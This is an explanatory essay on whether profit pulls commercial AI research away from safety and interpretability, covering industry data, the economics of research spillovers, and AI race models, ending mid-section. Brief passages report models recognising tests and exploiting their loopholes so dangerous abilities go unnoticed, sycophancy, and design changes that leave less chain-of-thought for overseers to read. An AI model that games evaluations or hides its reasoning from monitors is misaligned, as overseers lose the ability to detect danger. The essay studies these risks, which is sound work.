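# Does Commercial AI Research Favour What Sells over Safety and Understanding?

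## The claim and what it would take to show it

Commercial AI research is research on artificial intelligence that companies pay for and expect to profit from. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals run on models, which are large programs that learn from text and other data how to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. A few frontier companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to the same systems they study.

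Critics say the pursuit of profit pulls commercial AI research toward features that sell and high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which developers score and compare models), and away from making the systems safe and understanding how they work. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers: "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits."

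### From open laboratories to products

CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a 2025 article based on interviews with more than a dozen people in the field, describes an earlier period when Meta, Google and OpenAI hired leading scientists, gave them computing power and wide latitude, and let them publish. Facebook, now Meta, set up a laboratory called FAIR around 2013, where small teams could pursue projects that might fail. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the network design OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT.

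OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that its backers were putting in $1 billion and that it would make any advances public. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) reasoned that researchers without financial obligations could attend better to the human effects of their work. Critics now make more or less the same claim, and OpenAI is one of the organisations they have in mind.

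ChatGPT's success changed research priorities at Meta and Google. Former Meta employees told CNBC that managers directed researchers at FAIR, the company's AI laboratory, to work more closely with product teams, and that Meta's product-focused AI group took staff and computing power from FAIR. Google folded its research group Google Brain into DeepMind, the division that leads its AI product development, and DeepMind's chief executive reportedly tightened the vetting of papers before publication. Both companies reject the criticism, with Meta calling its commitment to FAIR strong and Google pointing to its continuing contributions to research. Some of the interviewees had left the companies and some spoke anonymously, which makes their account of motives less reliable, but the reorganisations are easier to check. The work that Meta reportedly gave lower priority was exploratory science unrelated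 to its core business, such as research on drug therapies. This is decent evidence that expected revenue guides the choice of projects, but it doesn't show whether safety research lost more than other long-range work did.

The building of leading models has moved almost entirely into companies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025, or 91.2 percent, to industry. Universities produced two on their own, and five came from collaborations between universities and companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 45. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations, so the figure describes a curated list, not a census. It also does not measure industry's share of all AI research, since universities still write most AI papers.

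Access has also narrowed. Developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 models and released it as open source for four; in 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Outsiders can still study many models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) the developers release, but they mostly cannot train a leading model themselves or check how a company trained its own. If profit does skew the companies' research, few others can make up for it.

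### Kinds of research, and where they run together

Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or unintended behaviour. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse and hidden functions), alignment (making the systems themselves less hazardous, for instance less dishonest) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the surrounding society). Interpretability is the degree to which people can tell why a model gives a particular output, and also the research that tries to increase it. Product work turns a model into something customers will pay for, for example by building an app, setting prices or connecting the model to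 a company's files, and need not yield new knowledge.

A company that trains a model to write software faster than its last one is doing capability research, and customers will pay for it directly. Such progress has been quick. Stanford HAI reports that the best performance on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent of the human baseline in a year, though it warns in the same report that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results. Fitting the model into a programmer's editor would be product work. The gain in capability could improve or reduce safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but a malicious user can also do more with it.

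A test written for safety can also measure commercially useful knowledge. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners wrote to measure hazardous knowledge in models and help researchers remove it. Amazon has run the test on its own models. The version in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, covering topics such as pathogen handling and toxin synthesis. Judged by its purpose, writing such a test is safety research, but a company that wanted a better laboratory assistant would also welcome a high score because the test measures knowledge of biology and chemistry.

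The test is also used in selling. Amazon's evaluators conclude that both models score in the range typical of frontier models. This compares them with other models but does not establish how much hazardous knowledge would be too much. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that accuracy on the chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons.

Suppose engineers build a tool that reads the numbers a model computes between question and answer, and flags answers the model appears to represent as false. Building this tool is interpretability research, and it is also safety research if the company uses the tool to catch deception. If the engineers use the same tool to find and fix the cause of the model's repeated arithmetic errors, they are doing capability research.

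Making models more capable can also make them harder to understand. Many current models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they act, and researchers read these notes to see what a model is trying to do. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI changed the design of its models so they can compute longer before writing each piece of the notes. This seems to make the models more capable and may leave overseers with less to read.

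The definitions above all classify work by its aim, which outsiders cannot observe. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose looking at its effects. They say a researcher who claims a safety gain should measure the change in both safety and general capability, and that the clearest gains raise safety while leaving capability about the same. They call an unintended rise in capability a "capabilities externality". (The rest of this discussion uses "externality" in its economic sense, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale.) One of their mixed cases is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. This can raise capability as well as safety, because people tend to rate competent answers highly.

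Two years later Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a related idea to safety benchmarks. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability and extracted the first principal component, the single weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 70 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Then they computed the rank correlation between that score and each model's result on a range of safety benchmarks, all arranged so that higher meant safer. Some of the results:

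| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Group bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a company could improve its "safety" results simply by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, so more capability research would not be expected to help with either. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across models shows what a score tends to follow, not what any one project achieved. Ren and colleagues also say that companies report such scores for public relations.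 That may well be true, but the correlations cannot establish a motive. They do show that counting research labelled "safety" could badly overstate how much companies do on safety.

### Four premises

With the terms in place, the claim comes apart into four statements:

1. Companies choose research projects by the return they expect from them.
2. They capture a smaller share of the value of safety research and interpretability than of capability research.
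3. Rivalry between companies widens this gap.
4. The work that earns less does in fact receive less money, staff and computing power.

The captured share is the fraction of a research result's total value to society that goes to the company funding the research. In a hypothetical example, a coding improvement is worth 100 to society and the company captures 30 percent, while a safety result is worth 200 and the company captures 5 percent. If each project costs 15, the company makes a net 15 on the coding project and loses 5 on the safety project, even though society would gain more from the safety project.

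Much depends on what "return" means in the opening premise. Hinton told Rogelberg in the same interview that researchers work on problems that interest them, which sounds like a rival explanation. Researchers also have some power. Curi (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, reports that sought-after scientists at OpenAI and elsewhere have repeatedly clashed with company strategy, and that the companies cannot do without them. A defender of the premise can reply that keeping such people happy is a way of earning money. That is partly fair, but if reputation, recruitment and the founders' conscience all count as returns, no decision could count against the premise, and it would no longer be a claim about profit. "Return" has to mean revenue, cost or company value over a stated period. The informative cases are those in which financial return conflicted with the company's other commitments.

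The premise about captured value needs estimates of who benefits from a given result and who pays for it. Listing the public benefits of safety research would not be enough, because capability research benefits the public too. The estimates would have to compare the share of the value that companies capture from each. Useful evidence on rivalry would compare companies, or the same company at different times, under stronger and weaker competition. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competition pressure among the things that can lead teams to cut corners, which makes the premise about rivalry plausible but does not measure the effect.

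The premise about what receives less describes an outcome, while the other three describe a pressure. The pressure could exist without producing that outcome if laws, donors or stubborn founders resisted it strongly enough. Safety research might also be small for other reasons, such as few people having the training for it or nobody yet knowing how to make progress on some of its problems. A count showing little safety research would therefore not be enough to show that the profit motive is responsible, nor would a sound economic argument be enough to show that the shortfall is large.

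### Skewed compared with what?

"Receives less" also needs a standard. At least three are in use, and people often slide from one to another.

One standard is what would be best for society. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest judging a line of work by how much risk it would remove, how many people already work on it, and how much progress extra resources would bring. This standard matters most, but people are least likely to agree on what it requires, because that depends on how probable and how bad the harms are. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite single-digit percentage estimates of existential risk from AI over the next century. Hinton, in Rogelberg, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent once superintelligence exists. The two figures rest on different conditions, but anyone who starts from the higher one will want considerably more safety research.

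University research is easier to observe, but it isn't quite the example of research without the profit motive that people sometimes take it to be. University researchers have to please funders, and Ren and colleagues note that some have reason to present capability work as safety work to win grants. Companies also change universities by hiring from them, a concern Frazier (2026) raises in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. Still, Stanford HAI finds that the growth in new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024 went into academic jobs. A university that cannot train a leading model will also do a different mix of research for that reason alone.

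The last standard is what the companies promised. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to Superalignment, its team for solving alignment before highly dangerous systems arrived. According to Lawfare, the team dissolved when its leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that it had been struggling for computing power. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) judges OpenAI and Anthropic by their founding principles and describes a race for market share displacing those principles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that balancing safety with profits is a struggle, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, but his admission doesn't establish which will prevail.

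A company can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a company promised to spend 20 percent of its research budget on safety but spends 10, while universities spend 5 and the best share for society would be 30. The company has broken its promise and spends far less on safety than society needs, but it still spends a larger share than universities do. If the best share were 8, the company would still have broken its promise, but it would be spending too much on safety. Leike's complaint is therefore good evidence about whether OpenAI kept its pledge, but not about whether a fifth of its computing power was the right amount to pledge.

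## Why a company captures little of the value of safety research

The expectation that companies will spend too little on safety research rests on an older argument about research in general. Around 1960, economists connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked why private business pays for less science than society would want. Their answer was, in effect, that a company captures too small a share of the value its research creates.

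### How knowledge escapes its owner

Richard Nelson set out the argument in 1959, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A firm that could collect the full value of its research would fund about as much of it as is best for society. But a firm can rarely collect the full value of basic research, which seeks general knowledge rather than a particular product. The findings may be useful in an industry the firm isn't in, or only as a starting point for other people's research, and any profit may be years away.

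Applied research also benefits firms that didn't fund it. As the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) explains, improvements to products and processes "spill over" to other firms. Those firms can free-ride, using the discovery without having paid for it, and their gain is an externality.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why the discoverer can't simply charge for the knowledge. Passing a result on costs very little, so the first buyer can reproduce it and end the seller's monopoly. A buyer also can't tell what a result is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. Patents solve only part of this. Arrow gives the example of a metal found, through elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To be rewarded in full, the tester would need a legal right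 to charge everyone who used the metal for that property, everyone whom the finding prompted to test similar metals, and everyone who benefited from those later tests. Patent law covers far less. Staff who change employers also spread knowledge.

Secrecy is the alternative, but Arrow thought it wasteful. A result costs almost nothing to share, so society loses whenever someone who could use it doesn't have it. He therefore expected private firms to underinvest in research, most of all in basic research, and society to make too little use of the results they kept secret. If a company keeps a safety tool secret, for example, its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before.

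The same argument applies to capability research, which also benefits other firms, as Google's Transformer benefited OpenAI. Firms still spend heavily on research. The forum post *R&D is a Huge Externality* puts private spending on research and development at $463 billion a year, against $138 billion of public money. Even if those figures are somewhat off, firms clearly invest despite capturing a low share of the value. A low share deters them when it is too low to justify a particular project. The claim about AI therefore depends on how much smaller a share firms capture from safety research than from capability research.

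Nelson's own reasoning gives some grounds for doubting that a company's share of the value is always low. He thought that firms with a broad range of products were better placed to profit from basic research, because they were more likely to have a use for an unexpected finding. A frontier company sells a general-purpose model to customers in many industries, so a better understanding of how models work could improve most of what it sells. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) also gave up his earlier assumption that basic research proceeds with little thought of practical use, because the history of the transistor had changed his mind. A team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led William Shockley to new theoretical work and a Nobel Prize. Nelson put computer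 science among the fields where people seek deep understanding in order to solve practical problems. Such research can be profitable for the firm that does it, even when others capture much of the value.

### Who would have to pay

The stronger reason to expect a difference between safety and capability is who benefits. Someone who buys a faster coding assistant pays for the speed. Research that prevents fraud written with a chatbot benefits people who would have lost their savings, but they may never have bought anything from the chatbot's developer. Even perfect patents wouldn't help the developer capture that value, because it has nobody to bill.

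By contrast, Arrow showed that an inventor can capture nearly all the value of an invention that just makes an existing product cheaper. Assume that the inventor can enforce a royalty and that competing producers sell at cost. A service costs 10 to provide and sells for 10. If an invention cuts the cost to 8, the inventor can charge a royalty of 2 while the price stays at 10, and so capture the entire gain. If a more radical invention cuts the cost to 2, the inventor may do best by letting the price fall to, say, 7 to sell more. The royalty is then 5, and customers save 3 on each unit. Arrow tentatively concluded that this creates a bias against major inventions. Much capability research aims at the kind of cost saving that a company can charge for, although leaks reduce the share it captures in practice.

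The share of a project's value that a company captures affects which project it chooses. Suppose a company can build either a new feature or a safety tool, each at a cost of 10. The feature brings in 20, for a profit of 10. The tool is worth 60 to society, of which 12 goes to the company's own customers, 28 to rival companies that copy the tool and to their customers, and 20 to the public. If the company can charge its customers 9 of their 12, it captures 15 percent of the tool's value and loses 1 on it.

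| Captured share of the tool's value | Return to the company | Profit | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 9 | −1 | Refuse the tool |
| One sixth | 10 | 0 | Break even on the tool |
| 25 percent | 15 | 5 | Profit from the tool, but earn more from the feature |
| One third | 20 | 10 | Earn the same from either |
| 50 percent | 30 | 20 | Prefer the tool |

Suppose the company would capture between one sixth and one third of the tool's value. With enough money and staff, it would build both the tool and the feature. If the two projects competed for the same engineers or computing power, it would build the feature, because the tool is the more profitable of the two only when the captured share exceeds one third. A profitable safety project can therefore lose out even if no one at the company thinks it is a bad idea.

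How the 60 is divided also affects which remedies might work. By licensing the tool to rivals, the company could recover some of their 28, but none of the public's 20. If licences brought in 6, the company would earn 15 in all, enough to justify the tool on its own but still less than the feature brings in.

Delay further increases the share of the tool's value that a company must capture. If the feature pays at once and the tool pays after five years, a company that discounts future income at 10 percent a year would value a later return of 20 at about 12.4 today. It would then need to capture about 54 percent of the tool's value to match the feature. Arrow also expected firms to avoid research partly because it is risky. He allowed that a large corporation running many small projects can act as its own insurer, which may describe a rich technology company fairly well.

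All these numbers depend on knowing what the tool is worth. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had both oversimplified uncertainty by assuming firms could assign a probability to every outcome, when in many real cases nobody had imagined the path the research would take. The arithmetic shows which quantities matter, but a company choosing between real projects would have to guess most of them.

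### Effort follows what the employer can measure

A company could value safety research at the right level and still get too little of it from its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. One of their cases was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

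In the model, an employee decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees imperfect signals of that effort and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each signal. The best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where t is the list of efforts, B their value to the employer, and C their cost to the employee. The last term is the cost of making the employee's income depend on noisy measurements: α is the list of pay rates, Σ describes how large the measurement errors are and how they vary together, and r is the employee's dislike of risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case where C depends only on total effort, so that an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Raising the pay rate for one task then draws effort away from the others.

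An AI researcher might be asked both to raise a model's score on a coding benchmark and to look for dangerous behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. The score is easy to see, but a month of searching that finds nothing may mean either that the model is safe or that the researcher didn't look very hard. A bonus for raising the score would lead the researcher to spend less time searching, even if the manager who set the bonus cared about both tasks. Better measurement of safety would help, but Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so a bonus based on one of those could again reward capability.

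Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to keep employees from neglecting work that is hard to measure. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives on competing tasks should be, and sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus is best. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A separate safety team on fixed pay would fit this advice and protect the team's time for safety work, but the company would still decide how many people and how much computing power the team gets. OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate, and Leike's complaint was about computing power.

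Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes an employer and an employee. It seems reasonable to extend it to investors and the company they own, if investors can track quarterly revenue but have no comparable figure for accidents avoided. This extension is an inference, which Holmstrom and Milgrom did not test on AI companies.

### The objection that customers pay for safety

One objection is that unsafe products cost customers money, so a developer can charge for reliability just as it charges for speed. A bank whose chatbot gives wrong advice about fees has to compensate people and loses some of its reputation, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, or switch to another developer that sells one. On this view, a developer captures about as much of the value of safety as it does of any other feature, and it has a commercial reason to invest in safety as long as customers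 notice when things go wrong.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Companies that sell AI would then lose revenue.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) turned the objection into a mathematical model. One provider trains a language model and sells access to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. The chatbot saves them money, but it might damage an agency's reputation by giving unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancelled booking. In the main version of the mathematical model, the provider bears none of these accident costs.

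Events run in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Everyone maximises profit and foresees what the others will do later, so Tsoy solves the stages from last to first.

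Safety investment here means collecting examples and training the model on them. The cost of accidents falls as examples accumulate, but each additional example reduces it by less. If the exponent that governs this decline is one half, for instance, it takes four times as many examples to halve the cost that training can remove. An example from the provider helps a firm less than one of the firm's own, which matches its business, but it helps every firm at once.

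Each firm has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall in what the provider supplies. If the target is 100 units and the provider's training supplies 60, the firm adds 40, but if the training supplies 120, the firm adds nothing. More effort by the provider therefore replaces effort by the firms without lowering the total.

The firms' target is higher than the level that would be best for industry profit, which counts the provider's profit together with theirs. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, and lower costs let it win business from its rivals. The firm counts that business as a gain, although for the industry much of it has only changed hands. The size of the effect follows from Tsoy's formulas. In them a firm's incentive to invest exceeds the industry's by the factor

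(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily customers swap one firm's product for another's. With five firms and γ at one half, the factor is 7/3. If the cost of accidents falls in simple proportion as examples accumulate (an exponent of 1), each firm's target is about one and a half times what would be best for the industry.

The target is above the level that maximises industry profit, but it may still be too low for society. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises what he calls market welfare, which adds consumers' benefit from the products they buy to industry profit. With the same five firms, the target is slightly below this level. It exceeds the level only with more competitors or more similar products. Market welfare is also a low standard for this purpose, because in the main version it doesn't directly count the harm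 that accidents do to consumers.

The provider, by contrast, earns from safety only through access fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Suppose it could spend 10 on extra training and save each of four firms 5 on their own training. The firms would gain 20 in total, but if the provider's bargaining power lets it collect 40 percent of that, it would receive 8 and decline to spend the 10. The captured-share problem therefore remains even though every beneficiary is a paying customer.

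The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for the extra training. In Tsoy's model they don't, because each negotiates alone, after the provider has invested. The provider also invests more under a flat subscription than under a charge per unit of text, because a per-unit charge makes the firms produce less and so shrinks the gain they share with the provider.

As long as the firms still add safety training of their own, the provider always invests less than would be best for the industry. Once it supplies so much that they stop, the fees reflect some of the advantage that each firm hopes to gain over its rivals. The provider may then still invest too little, but it may invest too much if it has strong bargaining power and the firms compete fiercely.

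### How far the objection reaches

Tsoy's results make it hard to argue that markets neglect safety altogether. Firms that offer a model to the public have a reason to pay for safety, and competition can strengthen that reason. But the claim about commercial research mostly concerns frontier companies, which are providers when they sell access to other businesses, and Tsoy's model predicts that providers will invest too little in safety. When a frontier company sells directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, an embarrassing failure damages its own name, and its incentive looks more like that of Tsoy's travel agencies. The same company could therefore capture a larger share of the value of safety research on some products than on others.

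Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, whose frequency falls predictably with more training. He also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful, that the firms are alike, and that access to the AI model doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. These simplifications are workable for ordinary errors, but we can learn little from them about a failure that happens rarely or has never happened, because there may be no regular accidents to learn from and no history of annoyed customers.

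The customer objection is also much weaker for such failures. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost society 60,000. A tool that removed the risk would be worth 60 to society, as in the earlier example. But a company worth 5,000 can't lose more than that, whatever the law says it owes, so avoiding the disaster is worth at most 5 to its owners. The tool costs 10, which is more than it is worth to them. Customers might make up some of the difference, but most of the protection would go to other people, and each customer would get it whether or not they paid.

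Customers must also recognise safety before they can pay for it, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder. More models can now tell a test from real use, and more exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. A buyer comparing two models faces something like Arrow's problem with information, because safety is hard to judge before the purchase. A developer that has done expensive safety work may therefore struggle to prove that its model is safer than one from a developer that skipped it.

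Companies still pay for some protection that mainly benefits outsiders. Bengio and colleagues say that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Most victims of such a weapon would not be the company's customers. In the same year, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and most risk management remains voluntary. This counts against the claim that a company spends nothing on protection unless a customer pays for it. The motive is unclear and could be conscience, fear of scandal or an expectation of stricter laws, and a published plan does not show how much a company spends.

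None of these works estimates how much of the value of safety research an AI company captures. Arrow and Nelson wrote decades before the industry existed, and Tsoy derives his results from assumed equations without fitting them to any company's accounts. He remarks that the economic incentives behind safety have received less attention than the technical methods. To make an estimate, a researcher would have to follow a particular safety improvement and record what it cost, how much more customers paid because of it, and what it was worth to rivals and to the public. The first two figures might be in the company's accounts. Estimating the value to the public would require putting a value on harm that didn't happen, to people the company may never have dealt with.

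## How rivalry between companies changes the choice

The provider in Tsoy's model invests too little in safety even though it has no competitors. Critics think competition between frontier companies makes the shortfall worse. A company that holds back a model to study its dangers may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't wait. It stands to lose even more if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage.

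Researchers have modelled this argument mathematically for about a decade. Most of the models describe a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. AGI is a much more distant goal than the short-term profits Hinton complained about, so the models apply to only part of the claim.

### From cutting corners to racing at a loss

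Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down, so its score rises with its ability and falls with the safety it chooses, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a firm that cuts safety improves its own chance of winning but also encourages its competitors to do the same.

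Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and with enmity, which is how much each team minds a rival winning, especially when willingness to take risks matters more than skill. That makes sense, because a team far ahead on skill can take precautions and stay ahead, while teams of similar skill can pull ahead only by being careless.

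*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the argument to companies. The winner might gain a better reputation, more data, hardware and talent, and customers who find it costly to switch. On this account, rivals could cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile even with these advantages. One might expect the cuts to stop there, because any further cuts would make winning a net loss.

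Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. They find that when more firms divide the same total resources, a larger part goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

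In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can also make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because firms can spend more on safety too, but make it more dangerous in a market above the critical size.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to move slowly and invest more in safety. If its rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off.

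### A small race, worked through

A simpler model, made up for illustration, reproduces these results. Each of n firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total that all firms put into speed. The winner's system fails with probability x, so a winner that put 30 percent into speed has a 30 percent chance of failure. If the system works, the winner gains V. If it fails, every firm loses dV.

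Suppose every firm has chosen the same x, and one considers adding a little more speed. Per unit of extra speed, and measured in units of V:

- its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/(n²x), and a win is worth 1 − x on average, because the system may fail;
- its own system becomes more likely to fail, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it wins, and costs it both the prize and the harm, 1 + d.

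In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

(n − 1)(1 − x)/(n²x) = (1 + d)/n

which gives

x = (n − 1) / ((n − 1) + n(1 + d))

| Number of firms | Share for speed, d = 0 | Share for speed, d = 1 | Each firm's expected payoff, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.20V |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | −0.14V |

The safety share falls as firms enter, from 80 percent with two firms to about 71 percent with five when d = 1. Firms spend on speed only because they are competing for the prize. If a lottery awarded the prize, extra speed would only add to a firm's risk, and firms would spend nothing on it, however many there were.

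Making firms bear all the harm their failures cause would greatly reduce the share for speed, even while they keep competing. With three firms and d = 1, each firm counts its own loss of V but ignores the 2V that the other two would lose if it failed. If it had to count all 3V, the share for speed would drop from 25 to about 14 percent. If it also had to pay for harm of 20V to the public, the share would be under 3 percent.

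With five firms, each expects to lose 0.14V, and all would be better off without the race. But if one firm quit, the remaining four would put 27 percent into speed, leaving the firm that quit with a 27 percent chance of losing V and no chance of the prize. Its expected loss would nearly double to 0.27V, so no firm quits.

The case of two firms with d = 1 shows the value of a promise. Both start at 20 percent. If one binds itself to 10 percent, the other's best reply is about 15.5 percent, because it can now beat a slower rival with less risk. The chance of failure falls from 20 to 13 percent. The firm that made the promise wins less often, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.20V to 0.22V, while its rival's rises to 0.38V. However, if the firm secretly went back up to 18 percent while the rival stayed at 15.5, its expected payoff would be 0.27V. A rival that suspects this has no reason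 to slow down, so the promise has to be credible.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified these forces in a hypothetical scenario. Three firms go through a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A slower firm has more time to learn about safety before each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer at each stage. A catastrophe at one firm destroys what all three stand to gain.

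Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce risk before a firm will accept it. He measures risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Under a common rule that binds all three firms, the only drawback of delay is that profits come later, and a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough. A firm deciding alone bears only a third of the hazard its speed creates but gets the whole benefit of earlier profits, which adds 0.50 percentage points to the reduction it requires. A head start also improves its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. A racing firm therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

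Gan then removes the forces one at a time:

| What drives the firms | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard they don't bear | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard they don't bear only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff lasts 18 months in the full race and 69 months under the common rule, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. How much of that drop comes from removing the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it second closes only 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. No single share is correct, because the two forces multiply each other, much as they do in the small model above.

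These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing firms would use half their computing power for capability research. He acknowledges that this choice largely determines the contest's share of the 8.3 percent. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and the harm that firms don't bear becomes the larger part. Below about 12 percent, no contest would be strong enough to make firms race at the assumed speed.

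Gan's results for the number of firms are just as sensitive to his assumptions. In his model, two firms put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the model's maximum. These figures assume a fixed total hazard divided among the firms. If each new firm adds its own hazard instead, the share for capability research can fall as firms enter, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

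Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one firm can achieve by slowing down. When one of the three firms in his model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with the rest of a surviving firm's value.

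Publishing results would work better in this model. If every firm released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Arrow worried that leaks of knowledge discourage research, but in a dangerous race that discouragement would be useful. Gan notes that in practice firms publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

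### Whether firms can watch each other

In Gan's model, firms choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while the more advanced firm is above the level safety has reached. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together only as fast as safety does.

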